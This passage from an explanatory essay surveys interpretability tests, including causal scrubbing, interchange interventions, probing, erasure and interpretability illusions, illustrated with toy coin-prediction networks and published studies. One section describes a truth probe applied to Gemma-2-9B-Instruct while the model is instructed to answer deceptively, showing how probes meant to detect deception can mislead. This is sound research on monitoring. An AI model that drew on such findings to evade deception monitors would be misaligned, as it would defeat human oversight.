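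In the addition example, the base input (1, 3, 5) has a partial sum of 4. Scrubbing could give L3 its activity on (2, 2, 9), which has the same partial sum, and give the unit that stores z its activity on (7, 0, 5), which has the same third number. It could give any unit that is irrelevant under the hypothesis its activity on a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 9 when all these replacements are made together.

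The result is a single score for a whole explanation, including its claims about what doesn't matter. The score is the percentage of the network's performance that survives the swaps, where 100% is normal performance and 0% is performance with shuffled labels. On a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, researchers tested a hypothesis about what each of three attention heads computes. Two versions that added different details about some of the heads scored 88% and 84%, and a version with all the details scored 72%. For heads that continue repeated patterns in text, the usual simple explanation scored 35%, and a more complicated one scored 86%.

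The two tests can give different results for an idle component. Suppose Network C's counter fed into the readout through connections with weights of zero. A hypothesis that both the slots and the counter supply the counts would pass scrubbing, because replacing the counter's value with an equal one changes nothing. An interchange intervention would show that the counter is idle, because giving it a different value wouldn't change the network's prediction. Scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, as its authors acknowledge.

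Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later commented on the post that he still thought this was the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation accounts for. But the low scores helped persuade the team to abandon interpretability work within months, and he doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy examples. In another comment, a member of the team regretted having thought the numbers were easy to interpret.

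### Reading an imperfect score

An interchange accuracy of 0.78 could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, and connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. Then they look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict group membership from an input's features, to check that the division also holds for new inputs.

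They tried this on a version of GPT-2, a small language model, that they had trained to evaluate a logical formula with 99.7% accuracy:

```
answer = (a and b) or c
```

The researchers deliberately started with an overly simple hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. At one location in the seventh layer, this hypothesis had an interchange accuracy of about 0.78. In the group of inputs it explained well, "a and b" was almost always false, so the answer was c. In the remaining inputs, "a and b" was mostly true. Swaps worked well within each group but poorly between the two.

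A location that holds only c would behave much like this. If a, b and c are each true half the time, then "a and b" is true a quarter of the time. After a swap at this location, the network combines the donor's c with the base's "a and b". The result matches the donor's answer if the donor's c is true, or if "a and b" has the same value in both inputs:

```
0.5 + 0.5 × (0.25² + 0.75²) ≈ 0.81
```

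The observed score is close to this, so it came from a missing variable and not from noise. When the researchers added "a and b" to the hypothesis and repeated the procedure, they found that the next missing part was "a" on its own. The procedure needs structured failures, because scattered ones would give the tester little help in revising the hypothesis.

Sampling causes a different kind of uncertainty, because a tester can usually try only some of the possible swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as an estimate of an average over two distributions, one for the inputs and one for the interventions. If the tester fixes the number of independent swaps n in advance, then with probability 1 − δ the true average lies within this distance of the measured one:

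```
margin = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )
```

With 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043. Reducing it to 0.02 takes about 4,600 swaps. The formula requires independent draws, so it wouldn't apply to the million swaps in the 2021 study, which reused the same 1,000 examples.

It also doesn't cover a tester who keeps checking the result and stops once it seems good enough. Asiaee gives wider intervals that stay valid however often the tester checks. The simplest version has a margin of 0.095 after 1,000 swaps. In his experiments, a version that accounts for how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps. Testers can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, if they weight each result to correct for how often they chose that kind of swap.

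The intervals apply only to interventions drawn from the chosen distribution. Asiaee points out that swapping each variable with probability 0.1 tests a different claim from swapping each with probability 0.5, because the higher probability alters the states much more.

### Swapping the coin networks' memories

The base run is three tails, after which all three coin networks predict 1/5. The donor run is heads-tails-heads. If the reference model receives the donor's counts, (2, 1), its prediction becomes 3/5.

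| Part copied from the donor | Network's prediction | Reference model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Network A's counts | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Network B's twenty slots | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Network C's idle counter | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| Network C's twenty slots | 3/5 | 3/5 |

Copying the idle counter doesn't change the network's prediction. That prediction therefore matches the reference model's only when the base and donor runs have the same correct prediction, which happens in one pair in eleven if both runs last ten flips. Swapping thus distinguishes the counter from the memory that Network C uses, which neither probes nor the exact simulation test could do.

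Network B passes perfectly, and it keeps matching the reference model if the run continues. After another head, for example, both predict 2/3. But passing adds no evidence beyond the network's ordinary predictions, because replacing the whole memory of a recurrent network has the same effect as running it on the donor's flips followed by the rest of the base's flips. That is an ordinary input sequence, so any network that predicts correctly on all sequences must pass.

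The same is true if Network B's readout looks up the stored sequence in a table, with a fraction for each of the 2.1 million possible sequences, instead of counting. Copying all twenty slots still gives 3/5. If the reference model's only variable is the complete pair (h, t), the swap test can't distinguish counting from table lookup, because the swap doesn't interfere with the computation that turns memory into a prediction.

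Treating h and t as separate variables makes the test more demanding. Copying only h from the donor gives the reference model two heads and three tails, so it predicts 3/7. Network A also predicts 3/7. In the counting version of Network B, the tester can copy the twenty head units and leave the tail units alone. Two slots then register both a head and a tail, which never happens in an ordinary run, but a readout that adds up the head units and tail units separately still gives 3/7. The lookup version has no entry for this state, so it can give the correct answer only by luck.

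This finer test exposes the table but still doesn't separate Network A from the counting version of Network B. To separate them, the tester has to check whether the subspace that seems to hold the variable also holds the separate inputs. Geiger and colleagues did this in their 2023 study by learning a second rotation within the subspace that the first had found. In one task, BERT judged whether a sentence still followed after one word was changed, which depends on whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". The first search found a subspace for this relation with an interchange accuracy of 1.00. Within it, the second search found the identity of the first word with an accuracy of 0.97 or 0.98. BERT had stored the two words, and later layers computed the relation between them, much as Network B stores flips and counts them afterwards. In the network that compared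 pairs of objects, the same search for the first object's identity reached only 0.51, so that network had kept the result of the comparison but not the objects.

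## Does the network use what can be decoded?

Network C's idle counter is a made-up example, and researchers disagree about how often trained networks contain anything like it. Defenders of decoding argue that training changes the weights only to improve the output, and that a later layer, much like a linear probe, starts by taking weighted sums of activations. If a variable becomes easy to decode from such sums, the most likely reason is that a later layer uses it. The agents that Lambrechts studied fit this account, because their hidden states gradually lost information about variables that didn't affect the reward.

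Critics reply that networks carry a lot of information simply because nothing removes it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes all the information a tester could decode from the part that later computations use, and does not treat decodability as evidence of use. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) traces the problem to the residual stream of transformers, which preserves information from layer to layer. This makes the stream convenient to probe, but it also means that a variable can remain readable where it has no effect.

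### Beliefs in untrained agents

The clearest cases of decoding without use come from untrained agents. In the bandit tasks of Mikulik and colleagues, networks with random weights already had low state dissimilarity, often not significantly different from that of the trained agents. Kuo and colleagues found the same in a two-armed bandit with episodes of 40 steps, but only for state dissimilarity from network to reference in the recurrent layers, where a map could already recover the optimal agent's state. Their other dissimilarity scores were high before training. An agent with random weights has not learned to use a record of successes and failures to choose levers, so the tester can decode a belief that doesn't guide the agent's behaviour.

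Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect". A large recurrent network with random weights is very likely to send each input history along its own path through the space of states. The state then identifies the history, and a sufficiently powerful probe can compute the belief from it. A single unit with a fixed, untrained weight a is enough to show how this works. For the coin, let the unit shrink its old value and add the new flip:

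```
sₙ = a · sₙ₋₁ + xₙ      (s₀ = 0; xₙ is +1 for heads and −1 for tails)
```

With a = 1/2, heads-tails-heads leaves the unit at 0.75 and tails-heads-heads leaves it at 1.25. Every sequence of up to twenty flips ends at a different value, so some function recovers the counts from that value. But the function is jagged, because neighbouring values can have different numbers of heads. For example, tails-tails-heads has one head and ends at 0.25, while heads-heads-tails has two and ends at −0.25.

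Other weights make probing much easier. With a = 0.99, the unit's value decays so slowly that it nearly equals h − t, the number of heads minus the number of tails. If a network has twenty such units, each with a different nonzero value of a, then after exactly twenty flips a linear probe can in principle recover every flip, because the units' values give twenty equations with only one solution. This untrained network is a version of Network B, because it stores the sequence and the probe computes the count.

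A separate state for each history can't be the whole explanation, because Mikulik and colleagues scored their map on new episodes, where a map that had only memorised histories would have failed. The untrained states must also vary fairly smoothly with the counts, as they do in the unit that forgets slowly. In untrained networks, the few directions that the map used held 93% to 98% of the variance. Neither Mikulik and colleagues nor Kuo and colleagues tested the reservoir explanation directly. One direct test would be to check whether a probe of an untrained agent can also recover the order of past rewards, which the optimal agent would have discarded.

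Untrained networks therefore provide a baseline for decoding. Trained networks clearly beat that baseline with the linear probe of Hennig and colleagues. With the more flexible map of the simulation test, the error for an untrained network can already be so low that training can barely reduce it. In that case, a low error after training is very little evidence of what the agent learned.

Trained agents can also fail to act on a belief that a probe can read. In the oracle bandit, one lever's payout reveals which other lever pays best. Kuo and colleagues trained a conventional agent on reward alone, and it learned to pull the informative lever first but did not consistently use what the payout revealed. Yet the map recovered the correct belief quite accurately from the agent's recurrent layer, with an average error about a thirteenth of its error when reading the narrow layer that follows.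 The recurrent layer affects the agent's choices only through that narrow layer, so some of the information was probably lost on the way to the output. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the errors varied greatly between training runs.

A wrong answer doesn't always mean that later layers have lost the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) separates the network's last internal state R, the scores S that it computes from R for each possible answer, and the top-scoring answer Ẑ. If Z is the correct answer and H measures the remaining uncertainty about it, then:

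```
H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)
```

A probe on R that outperforms the network's own answers hasn't necessarily found information that the output stage discarded. Suppose a network always gives its highest score to the first answer, but the score of the second answer shows exactly which answer is correct. The scores still contain that information, and it is lost only when the network picks the answer with the highest score.

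### Removing a variable

If a network uses a variable, removing it should change the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) turned this idea into a test for language models. The tester erases a property such as part of speech from the representation of a word, passes the altered representation to the layer that predicts words, and measures how the predictions change. For a linear probe that reads direction w, the simplest erasure subtracts the part of the activations z that lies along w:

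```
z′ = z − (w · z / ‖w‖²) w
```

Subtracting one direction may leave others from which a new probe can recover the property, so practical methods try to remove everything a linear probe could use. The study found that a high probing score did not mean the model used the property for its main task.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on a task that required a linguistic property, such as tense or the number of the subject, with models whose task didn't require it. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. This was true even when the models learned their word vectors from scratch, so the information the task didn't require did not come only from pretrained word vectors.

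More recent work finds the same gap between decoding and use in other kinds of network. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses strings of nested brackets, whose correct structure is known exactly. Probes could still decode nesting depth and distance on strings unlike the training data, but removing the subspaces the probes read had almost no effect on behaviour. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines recurrent models that solve Sudoku and maze puzzles. Many task variables were linearly decodable, but removing the probes' directions had little effect, or no more than removing random directions.

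Erasure can also produce false alarms. After heads-tails-heads, the version of Network B with separate head and tail units normally predicts 3/5. Erasing the direction that a linear probe for h reads makes the head units sum to zero, so the readout counts no heads and one tail, and predicts 1/3. The tester might conclude that the network stores h, but the erasure has only damaged the slots from which the readout counts. Erasure gives the right answer on Network C's counter alone, because the prediction doesn't change.

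### A network that counts objects

Removal experiments mostly show variables that a probe can read but the network doesn't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both this mismatch and its opposite, in which the network uses a variable that a probe can't read. They studied a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector of activations, called a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the whole image, and the classifier normally reads only this one. They trained a twelve-layer network to count between one and ten black shapes, either small squares or rectangles three patches long, and it reached 100% accuracy.

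They then trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single token. To test for causal effects, they copied tokens between runs on two images, one containing objects A and B and the other containing only A. This is a form of interchange intervention without a reference model.

In the early layers, copying B's token into the one-object run changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, and replacing B's token with an empty one changed it from 2 to 1, as expected. No probe could decode the total count well from these layers.

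In the middle layers, Huang and Chang copied the token for A, an object present in both images, from the two-object run into the one-object run. The answer changed from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1. So by these layers A's token carried some information about the rest of the image, even though the probes could not read the count from it accurately. In the last layers, the probes could read the count accurately, but copying the token no longer had any effect.

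| Token | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Count hard to decode; copying changes the answer | Count decoded with over 90% accuracy; copying has no effect |
| CLS | Count decoded with over 90% accuracy; copying has no effect | Network's own classifier reads the count; copying changes the answer |

Part of this follows from the network's design. The classifier receives only the CLS token from the last layer, so the object tokens there can't affect the answer. But in an example with four objects, copying the rectangle's token stopped working from the tenth layer onwards, even though later layers could still have used it.

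Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers the network is still moving information from the object tokens into CLS. If so, a copied CLS token has no lasting effect because later layers change it again. They call this account preliminary, but it shows why a failed swap doesn't rule out that the network uses the variable. The network may use it and then restore the original value.

The finding that the count is hard to decode from some layers also calls for caution. Each probe read 768 activations but was trained on only about 750 images, so it could easily overfit. It was also linear and read one token at a time, while the count might be stored nonlinearly or spread over several tokens. The same probes succeeded in other layers, so the layers probably do differ. Huang and Chang saw the same pattern in 20 pairs of images, but all their results come from a single trained network.

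### What the truth probe reads

Even when a probe finds a direction that matters, its weights may reveal little about why it matters. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that detects whether a factual statement is true. They applied it to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model, while the model was instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

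To see what the probe was reading, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of features from a large dictionary, here 16,384 of them. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ, the probe's score is approximately:

```
w · z ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)
```

They ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the probe, |w · dᵢ|, and then by how much a small change in each feature shifted the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one. They then removed sets of 16 features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer changed.

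| What they removed | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by match to the probe and strength together | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Features that best match the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Features to which the model is most sensitive | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The features that best match the probe moved the probe's score about three times as much as the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. The model still replied "True" or "False" every time, so the changed answers weren't a sign that it had stopped working. The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and an equal number of features matching only the probe changed 8.5%.

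Despite the paper's title, this probe does find something causal, since removing its whole direction changed 18.1% of answers. The first row of the table also partly supports the defenders, because removing the features that contribute most to the probe's score in practice had nearly as large an effect. It is a mistake to judge a feature's importance from the weights alone, because a feature can point exactly along w and still contribute almost nothing if its strength fᵢ is almost always zero. The results come from one model, one layer and one dictionary, and most answers stayed the same even without the probe's direction.

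### When probes and causal tests agree

Small arithmetic networks provide some of the best evidence for decoding because researchers can list the possible methods in advance. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² − b² modulo 113. The network could square both numbers and subtract, or multiply a + b by a − b.

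Linear and nonlinear probes on the attention layer's output both decoded the squares almost perfectly but decoded the sum and difference very poorly. A causal abstraction analysis also gave strong evidence for the squares over the sum and difference, and erasing the variables gave weak evidence for them.

The probes were informative here because the network had discarded information. Squaring can give the same result for different inputs. For example, the squares of 3 and 110 both leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 113. If only the squares remain, no probe can recover a + b, however flexible it is. The probes' failure on one pair of variables was therefore as useful as their success on the other.

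Lepori and colleagues also proposed their own method, circuit probing, which searches the weights for a part of the network that computes the variable. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the network and choose one attention or feed-forward block.
2. Learn which neurons in the block to keep, so that the block's outputs cluster by the value of the variable. A penalty favours keeping few neurons.
3. Take one example output for each value and classify new outputs by the nearest example. High accuracy suggests that these neurons compute the variable.
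4. Switch off these neurons in the full network and see whether its answers get worse.

Circuit probing gives the tester less freedom than an ordinary probe, because it can only select parts of a computation the network already performs. In a second experiment, the network had to solve one of two tasks, each with one irrelevant input. Circuit probing and linear probes found only the variables the current task needed, while nonlinear probes also found the irrelevant variable.

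Linear probes also failed in a third experiment, where the task was to compute a² + b, again modulo 113. They decoded b² with 100% accuracy, although the causal abstraction analysis found that the network did not use b² at any stage of training. The network needs b, and b determines b², so a probe that can recognise each value of b only has to learn the matching square. Circuit probing scored 54.9% on b², close to its chance level of 50%.

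In the same experiment, erasure wrongly made b² look causal. Removing all linear information about b² also destroyed b itself, so the network's accuracy fell. Circuit probing's last step had a similar problem, since switching off the neurons selected for b² also ruined the network's performance. Lepori and colleagues reply that the low score in the third step had already ruled those neurons out. This reply is reasonable, but it means their causal step can't be trusted without their decoding step.

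Another reason causal tests need decoding is that patching, as Huang and Chang point out, shows that a token influences the answer but not what information in the token is responsible. In another example, they copied the rectangle's token from an image of three objects into an image with the rectangle alone. The answer rose to 2 but never reached 3, so the token didn't carry a reliable total. If they had swapped tokens only between images of two objects and one, the results would have looked exactly like the transfer of a count.

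### Which conclusions survive

A successful probe is evidence that a variable is available at a particular place in the network. To argue that training put it there, the tester also needs to run the same probe on an untrained network of the same design. A stricter control, suggested by the comparison in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, is to train a second network on the same inputs for a task that doesn't need the variable. For the coin, that task could be repeating the latest flip. If h is as easy to decode from this second network as from the predictor, its presence in the predictor is poor evidence that training for prediction created it.

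Neither control shows that the network uses the variable. To find out, the tester must change the variable and compare the effect on the output with that of an equally large change in a random direction. It also helps to test other variables that are easy to calculate from the suspected one, or vice versa. Otherwise the tester may mistake b for b², or a stored sequence for counts calculated from it.

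When changing a decoded variable has no effect, controls are needed to check whether the network really doesn't use it. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a probe accurately decoded beliefs from OLMo-2-1B, but replacing those beliefs had no effect. Replacing the entire activation vector also had no effect, so a slight error in the probe's direction can't explain the result. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, a model's estimate of its conversation partner's expertise was most decodable at layer 8, where changing it had no effect. Making the same change past the network's midpoint recovered most of the effect. Testing only layer 8 would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the model didn't use the estimate, although this result comes from only one model and 28 base conversations.

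Sometimes the intervention doesn't work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a language model along the direction found by a probe. The steering failed a check the researchers had specified beforehand, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model used the decoded answer.

When a probe fails to decode one variable but succeeds on a comparable one, the failure can be evidence against a hypothesis even without an intervention. This happened with the sums and squares in the arithmetic network. When a probe succeeds, either the network or the probe itself may have computed the variable, depending on how much computation the probe is allowed.

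## How flexible may the map be?

Like probes, the maps in the simulation and swapping tests can miss a real match if they are too simple, or create a false match if they are complicated enough to carry out the reference model's computation themselves. Philosophers debated an extreme form of this problem decades ago.

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary physical object, such as a rock, runs every finite state machine that takes no input. Suppose the machine alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can give its successive states different labels, s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the machine does, but only because we chose definitions that produce this sequence.

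David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's map covers only the states the rock went through, and that a real implementation must also make the right transitions from states it could have been in. But he found that even this requirement is too easy to satisfy. A system with a clock and a dial can satisfy it for any machine without inputs. For machines with inputs, a system can satisfy it by recording every input, provided its outputs are right. He therefore proposed his stricter criterion, which matches the two systems part by part.

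Network B keeps such a record, so for any reference model that predicts correctly, some function translates the network's slots into that model's states, however strange those states are.

### What a rigid map misses

Suppose a version of Network A packs both counts into a single number, 21h + t. Each head adds 21, each tail adds 1, and the readout divides by 21 to recover h as the quotient and t as the remainder. This network keeps a running count, but no rotation can separate h from t because both are stored in one number.

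Suppose the base run is three tails and the donor is heads-tails-heads, so the network holds 3 in the first run and 43 in the second. If the tester copies the whole number 43 into the base run, the network predicts 3/5, but the reference model predicts 3/7 when only h changes. A map that can divide by 21 splits 3 into (0, 3) and 43 into (2, 1). The tester can then copy only the 2 and write back 2 × 21 + 3 = 45, and the network predicts 3/7, matching the reference model. Testers restricted to rotations would therefore reject a correct hypothesis about this network.

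### A map without limits

Causal abstraction as such does not require a simple map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the tester may use any invertible function to recode a layer's activations before a swap and undo the recoding afterwards. They proved that under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, as long as the swapped values come from runs on real inputs. The assumptions are:

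- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
- Every layer responds differently to different inputs, so it loses no information.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to assign some to each of the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The network that adds three numbers shows why so little is needed. Suppose the hypothesis is that it computes x + y first, but it actually computes y + z first. The base input is (1, 3, 5) and the donor is (4, 5, 6), so swapping in the donor's x + y should give 9 + 5 = 14. Since the activations identify the input, the map can recode them as the partial sum x + y and a label for everything else. The swap then combines the donor's partial sum, 9, with the base's label. If no ordinary input has this combination, the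 map can translate it into any unused activations from which the network outputs 14. The map therefore produces the correct answer even though the network never computed x + y.

Sutter and colleagues say their proof relies on a form of extreme overfitting, because the map needs perfect information about the network. The theorem does not establish whether a tester could learn such a map from data, so they tried to learn one, using a reversible neural network as the map, and measured interchange accuracy on examples held out from training.

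Their first task was again to compare two pairs of objects. Accuracy fell substantially in the third layer with rotations, as in the original study, but was nearly perfect in every layer with the nonlinear map. It therefore no longer seemed to show where the network holds the variables. On a network with random weights, the most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy in its best run.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". The hypothesis was that the model computes whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses this to choose a name. Of the four model sizes, only the two larger ones, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the nonlinear map reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models of all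 four sizes.

The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because they don't solve the task. They do satisfy the assumption about lost information, since a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different activations to different inputs. The activations therefore contained enough information for the map to compute the answer, much as untrained recurrent agents retain enough of their history for a probe to compute a belief. An eight-layer map fitted the largest model almost perfectly at every training step, although the model began to learn the task only at about step 3,000.

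Learning such a map isn't always possible in practice. In the task with pairs of objects, interchange accuracy for the hypothesis that the network stores the first object stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still being too small. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, interchange accuracy was low. The 100% score therefore depended on testing the map with names used in training.

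### Several algorithms in one small network

Simple maps don't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could try every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two bits is true. The researchers listed groups of units and tested whether each group played the role of an intermediate variable in a candidate algorithm.

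Only two algorithms for XOR were tested, and both achieved perfect interchange accuracy, each in several different places in the network. A search that started instead from parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own found many such parts, and several consistent interpretations of each.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so each hypothesis makes few predictions that a swap could contradict. Larger tasks should rule out more hypotheses. But even perfect interchange accuracy for one algorithm doesn't refute a rival that the tester hasn't tried. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could drop the demand for a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help to control it. That would be reasonable for someone who wants to steer a network, but it gives up the claim that the network runs one particular computation rather than another.

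### Reviving the idle counter

Swapping single units exposed Network C's counter as idle. A tester who learns a rotation can reach the opposite verdict. Suppose episodes last at most sixteen flips, so the last four slots stay empty. Let c be the direction of the counter's unit for h, and let s₁₇ to s₂₀ be the directions of the head units in the last four slots. The tester swaps along one direction:

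```
v = [ c + ½(s₁₇ + s₁₈ + s₁₉ + s₂₀) ] / √2

new state = base state + [ v · (donor state − base state) ] v
```

With three tails as the base and heads-tails-heads as the donor, the counter's values for h are 0 and 2, and the last four slots are empty in both runs. The swap adds 1 to the counter and 1/2 to each of the four head units. The readout ignores the counter, but it now adds up two heads and three tails and predicts 3/7, as the reference model does. The predictions match for every pair of runs of up to sixteen flips, so the idle counter passes with an interchange accuracy of 100%.

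Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) identified this effect in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion. It combines two directions. One, like the counter, distinguishes the inputs but is disconnected from the output. The other, like the empty slots, is dormant, meaning that it barely varies across ordinary inputs but would change the output if something activated it. Swapping along the sum of the two directions uses the difference in the first to activate the second.

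Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2, using the same kind of sentence about two people. Earlier work had found that the model marks the position of the repeated name and that a feed-forward layer in between contributes little. This layer has 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can't affect anything later. Distributed alignment search found one direction in this layer and another in the residual stream. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and swapped activations along what remained.

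| What they swapped | Fall in the preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

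A fall of more than 100% means that the model came to score the wrong name higher than the right one on average. Without the disconnected part, the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, but the feed-forward direction lost most of its effect.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject both the evidence and the word "illusion". They consider an interchange accuracy of 4.2% a failure to find anything, since they had seen about 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had argued that accuracy is too strict a measure here, because several components contribute to the same signal and three of this strength would together change the answer. The first row of the table supports Makelov and colleagues. Replacing the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, so there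 must be some explanation for why replacing one direction within it removes almost half of that preference.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. They use an example from the original paper, a network with three hidden units that simply copies its input:

```
hidden units:  (x, 0, x)
output:        0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x
```

The third unit carries the signal. They split its direction into a part that can affect the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected remainder. Changing the input from 1 to 5 by a swap along the third unit gives an output of 5, but their calculation with the first part alone gives 1.8. The output is lower only because the vector is shorter. A swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the first part to that length gives 5 again, despite the claim in a footnote of the reply that rescaling would make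 the effect worse. The direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory, the sum of the first two units, also gives 5 when rescaled. The example therefore shows that the test can miss bad directions, not that it rejects good ones.

Their broader objection is harder to answer. Inputs vary the activations in many directions, and a genuine representation need not avoid the directions that later layers ignore. A change of coordinates can also turn the supposedly illusory direction of the three-unit network into the genuine one, as Makelov and colleagues themselves point out. We can redescribe Network C in the same way, by saying that its counter and empty slots contain two copies of h whose effects on the readout always cancel.

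Whether this is an illusion depends on whether the division into units and connections counts as a fact about the computation. I stipulated the division for Network C, and a transformer's designers stipulate it for the transformer. To redescribe the GPT-2 case this way, a tester would have to mix activations from separate components of the model. Makelov and colleagues also expect to find such a direction in almost any feed-forward layer between two components that communicate. They think it implausible that so many layers contain hidden signals that happen to cancel.

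### Parasite features

The illusion in GPT-2 used a dormant direction. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that directions the model normally uses can cause the same problem, even if they are unrelated to each other.

One example starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "the key" leads to "is" and "the keys" to "are". The example adds a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior doesn't change. But a map can combine the neuron with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Copying the value along this combined direction from a run on "the woman" into a run on "the man" then makes the model prefer "are". This makes it look as though the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural, but the model follows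 no such rule.

The combination needs a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, and a steering direction, which changes the output when something pushes the activations along it. A parasite feature links two such directions that are causally unrelated in the model's ordinary computation. The algebra of a swap shows how a linear map can do this:

```
new state = base state + [ r · (donor state − base state) ] w,   where r · w = 1
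```

The swap reads a difference along r and writes it along w. A rotation forces r and w to be the same direction, but a general invertible linear map lets them point in different directions and can amplify the difference being written. The tester can therefore read along the discriminative direction and write along the steering direction. With such a map, one empty slot is enough for Network C. Reading c and writing c + s₂₀ puts two heads in the last slot, and the prediction is again 3/7.

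The theorem in *Parasite Features* says when this must succeed. The gain, meaning how far a unit of difference along r moves the state in the steering direction, has to lie between two limits:

```
distance needed to cross        <  gain  <    distance to the nearest boundary
  the output boundary                         ────────────────────────────────
──────────────────────────────                      spread within a group
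minimum gap between the groups
```

If the gain is above the lower limit, a donor from the other group always pushes the state far enough to change the output, and if it is below the upper limit, a donor from the same group never does. When the groups are tight and well separated, some gain lies between the two limits, and the false algorithm passes for every pair of inputs. This holds even if the two directions are at right angles and concern unrelated concepts. A similar theorem holds for rotations, under stricter conditions.

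The researchers' experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They rotated all the activations, applied an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and then swapped one of the two resulting coordinates.

The first experiment tested the gender rule on Pythia-1b. The training sentences all had singular subjects, and the map had to make a feminine subject produce a plural verb. The map had a strong effect across the model's layers, while plain rotations had a weaker, less consistent effect. Nobody would seriously propose this rule, so the result shows that a high score doesn't require a sensible hypothesis.

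The second experiment tested a hypothesis that researchers had seriously proposed: when Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it computes 7 + 4 = 11 and stores a variable for the carried 1. If the tester replaces this variable with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. A mechanistic interpretability benchmark had included the variable as a plausible target. Rotations had failed to find it, even though the model answers more than 99% of such questions correctly. The slightly more flexible map found a subspace with high interchange accuracy in layer 20.

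The researchers then removed this two-dimensional subspace from the model's activations. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% ± 0.13. The subspace may have mattered slightly more than a random one, but a model that relied on it for carrying would have made far more mistakes. The small drop isn't conclusive, because a model can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

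A further check makes the carry interpretation much less convincing. The researchers trained new maps to change the answer by n, rather than ten, whenever the carry differed. A carried 1 is always worth ten, yet the maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every n from 1 to 9. Success at ten is therefore poor evidence of a carry variable, because the same method would have appeared to find a carry worth seven. The original map may still have found something genuine, since each n had its own map. Sutter, Yao and colleagues add that the model may still have a carry variable that is stored nonlinearly.

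### Plotting outputs across the subspace

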